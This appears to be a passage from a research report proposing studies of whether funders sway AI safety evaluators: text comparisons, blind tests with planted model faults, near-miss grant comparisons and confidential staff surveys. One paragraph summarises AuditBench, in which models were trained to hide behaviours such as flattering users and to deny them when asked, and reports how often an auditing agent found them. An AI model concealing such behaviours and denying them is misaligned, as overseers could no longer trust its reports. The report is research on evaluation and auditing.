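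This study could separate selection from influence by measuring the effect of closures separately from changes within surviving groups. Suppose five groups devote 60% of their text to loss of control and five devote 20%, for an average of 40%. If three of the groups at 20% close and the others don't change, the average rises to about 49%. If the actual average afterwards is 52%, then about nine points of the increase come from closures and three from changes within the surviving groups. Tracking individual authors would also show whether a surviving group's text changed because its authors changed their views or because its staff changed.

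The number of groups limits what such a study can prove. With three former grantees and three comparison groups, there are 20 ways to choose which three count as grantees. Even if all three grantees changed more than all three comparison groups, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20.

Researchers can record the groups' views before large grants in 2026 could affect them. An overseer's first large grant from Longview Philanthropy or the OpenAI Foundation would make a better test than Epoch AI's latest grant from Coefficient Giving, since Epoch already depended on Coefficient. Even then, the funder chooses whom to support and when, perhaps because it has noticed the group's views changing. Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024 has the same problem, since the foundation chose which areas to leave.

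### Blind evaluations with planted faults

Evaluators' errors are easier to measure if somebody knows the right answers. A neutral organiser could plant faults in some of a set of AI models and give the whole set to several evaluators. Each evaluator would submit a report before seeing anyone else's. Researchers would count how often pairs of evaluators missed the same fault, and compare pairs that share a funder with pairs that don't.

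Government institutes have shown that several organisations can test the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a late-2024 pilot in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In Singapore's first test, the model scored 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American test. The institutes then shared their code and logs and traced the differences to technical settings, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

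Sharing code was sensible if the aim was a correct score. But a study of error correlation needs the scores from before the evaluators corrected them together, because joint correction either removes errors or makes them common to everyone. The institutes suggested registering test plans in advance, which would help preserve a record of what each evaluator did on its own.

Later exercises were larger but no closer to blind testing. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how Britain's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the same two models for hacking skills. They agreed on a common set-up, then divided the remaining experiments and the analysis. In another part of that exercise, reviewers from several countries judged whether AI agents had behaved safely. According to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, the reviewers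 could refer to verdicts from two AI judges. They still disagreed with the judges in about 23% and 28% of cases, but the figures might have been higher if the reviewers had not seen the verdicts.

The number of participating countries also overstates the number of separate evaluations. Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models themselves in all three of the network's published exercises. There is no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them.

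Researchers can also plant faults in models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent that investigated them by ordinary conversation identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. When it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it succeeded in 30.9%, but the change varied by behaviour. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 without it, while its successes for a hidden concern with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Two evaluators could therefore have similar overall scores but miss different faults, so researchers would have to compare their results fault by fault.

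A test needs many faults to find a rare shared blind spot. If the blind spot covers 5% of dangers, the organiser needs 59 randomly chosen faults for a 95% chance of including at least one from it. If five evaluators each miss 20% of dangers independently, there is about a 2% chance that all five miss the same fault at least once in the 59. A single fault that all five miss would therefore be strong evidence of shared error, while finding no such fault among the 59 would count against a blind spot of that size.

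The main weakness of this test is that the organiser can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. If the organiser shares the evaluators' assumptions, the test will leave out the dangers that all of them overlook. People outside the usual funding network should therefore design some of the faults. The test would also need new models, since evaluators can study the ones that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

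Evaluators may also try harder when they know someone is testing them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests hiding test cases among evaluators' routine work, a method borrowed from forensic laboratories. This would be difficult to do with an evaluator who works inside a developer's offices, but easier with one who receives models remotely.

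Even if evaluators missed the same faults, the pattern wouldn't show why. To test for influence, the organiser could randomly choose which reports the funder will read and tell each evaluator before work starts. If evaluators found or reported fewer unwelcome faults when they expected the funder to read the report, selection couldn't explain the difference, because the same evaluators would have worked under both conditions. The organiser could test for leniency in the same way by randomly changing the developer's name on a model, as long as evaluators had agreed beforehand that some labels might be false.

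### Applicants who just missed a grant

Funders hold data that could separate selection from influence better than any public data. Suppose a funder scores its applicants and supports everyone above 70. A group that scored 71 is probably much like one that scored 69, except that it got the money. Researchers could compare what the two groups published before the decision and in the years after it.

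It would be evidence of the funder's influence if the winners moved towards its views and the near misses did not, and evidence against it if the two groups stayed alike. Researchers could also use the full set of applications to test for selection. Independent reviewers could rate each proposal's quality without knowing the funder's decision, and researchers could then check whether the funder had preferred applicants who already agreed with it over equally good ones who didn't. They should take applicants' views from work published before the call for proposals, since applicants may tailor their proposals to the funder.

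The main confounder is what happens to rejected applicants. Some will close and publish nothing. Others will find another funder or adopt this funder's views before reapplying, which would make the funded and rejected groups look more alike. Scores may also predict funding decisions poorly if staff make many exceptions.

Few groups are likely to fall close to the funding cutoff. A study with 30 winners and 30 near misses would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take nearly 400 of each. Funders could pool their records to enlarge the sample, and any funder that chose among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison a randomised trial.

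These tests would require funders to open their files, including applications that groups sent in confidence. An outside researcher could work on the funder's premises and publish only totals, but would need a guarantee that the funder couldn't stop publication. Applicants to future rounds could consent in advance.

### Asking staff in confidence

Overseers' staff know about some decisions that never become public. A confidential survey could ask current and former staff whether, in the past two years, their organisation had dropped a topic, delayed a report or softened a finding because of how a funder might react. It should also ask whether they had done so because of how a developer might react, for comparison.

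If funders influence what groups say, people in groups that rely heavily on one funder should report more cases of softening their statements, especially shortly before a renewal. If people reported equally few cases whatever their funding, that would count against fear of the funder and deliberate conformity. It would not be evidence for or against selection, because a group whose views already match the funder's has no reason to soften anything.

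Some staff won't trust a promise of confidentiality, particularly in an organisation of 20 people. The researchers could protect them by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody could then tell whether a particular "yes" was true. If 60% of people answered "yes", the true rate would be about (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 20%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise, and with 100 respondents the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 39%.

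Self-deception is a bigger problem than secrecy. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that bias can unintentionally affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue. Someone who has adapted to a funder may sincerely remember dropping a project because it seemed unimportant. But editors often soften findings for good reasons, and former staff may bear grudges. Asking for dated examples would help, as would comparing published reports with any drafts people were willing to share.

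Nobody seems to have published such a survey of AI overseers. The nearest example is *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*, in which a grantmaker asked 47 relatively senior people whether two planned grant programmes for measuring language models would do more good than harm. The grantmaker worried that better measurements might speed up AI development and wanted criticism of its plans, but it didn't ask whether grantees had held anything back.

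### Which studies to run first

The table ranks the five studies by the resources they would likely need, including the effort of getting access to data, and by how well they would separate selection from influence. A rank of 1 means the fewest resources or the best separation. The rankings are rough judgements.

| Study | Cost | Separating selection from influence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
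| Confidential staff survey | 1 | 3 | People may not notice or admit their own conformity |
| Text before and after a funding shock | 2 | 2 | Few groups, and other events at the same time |
| Errors on resolved forecasts | 3 | 5 | Too few resolved questions |
| Winners and near misses | 4 | 1 | Funders must open their files |
| Blind evaluation with planted faults | 5 | 4 | Evaluators' time |

Blind evaluation would rise to second among the five studies at separating selection from influence if the organiser randomly chose which reports the funder would read. It is also the only one that directly measures shared blind spots in safety testing. But if five evaluators each spent two days on each of 59 faulty models, they would need 590 working days in total, plus time for the models without faults.

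The staff survey and the text study could start immediately, since neither needs a funder's permission. The forecast comparison needs an early start because it is slow. If two pairs of forecasters each had 100 unrelated questions resolve a year, telling a correlation of 0.3 in one pair from 0.2 in the other would take almost 14 years.
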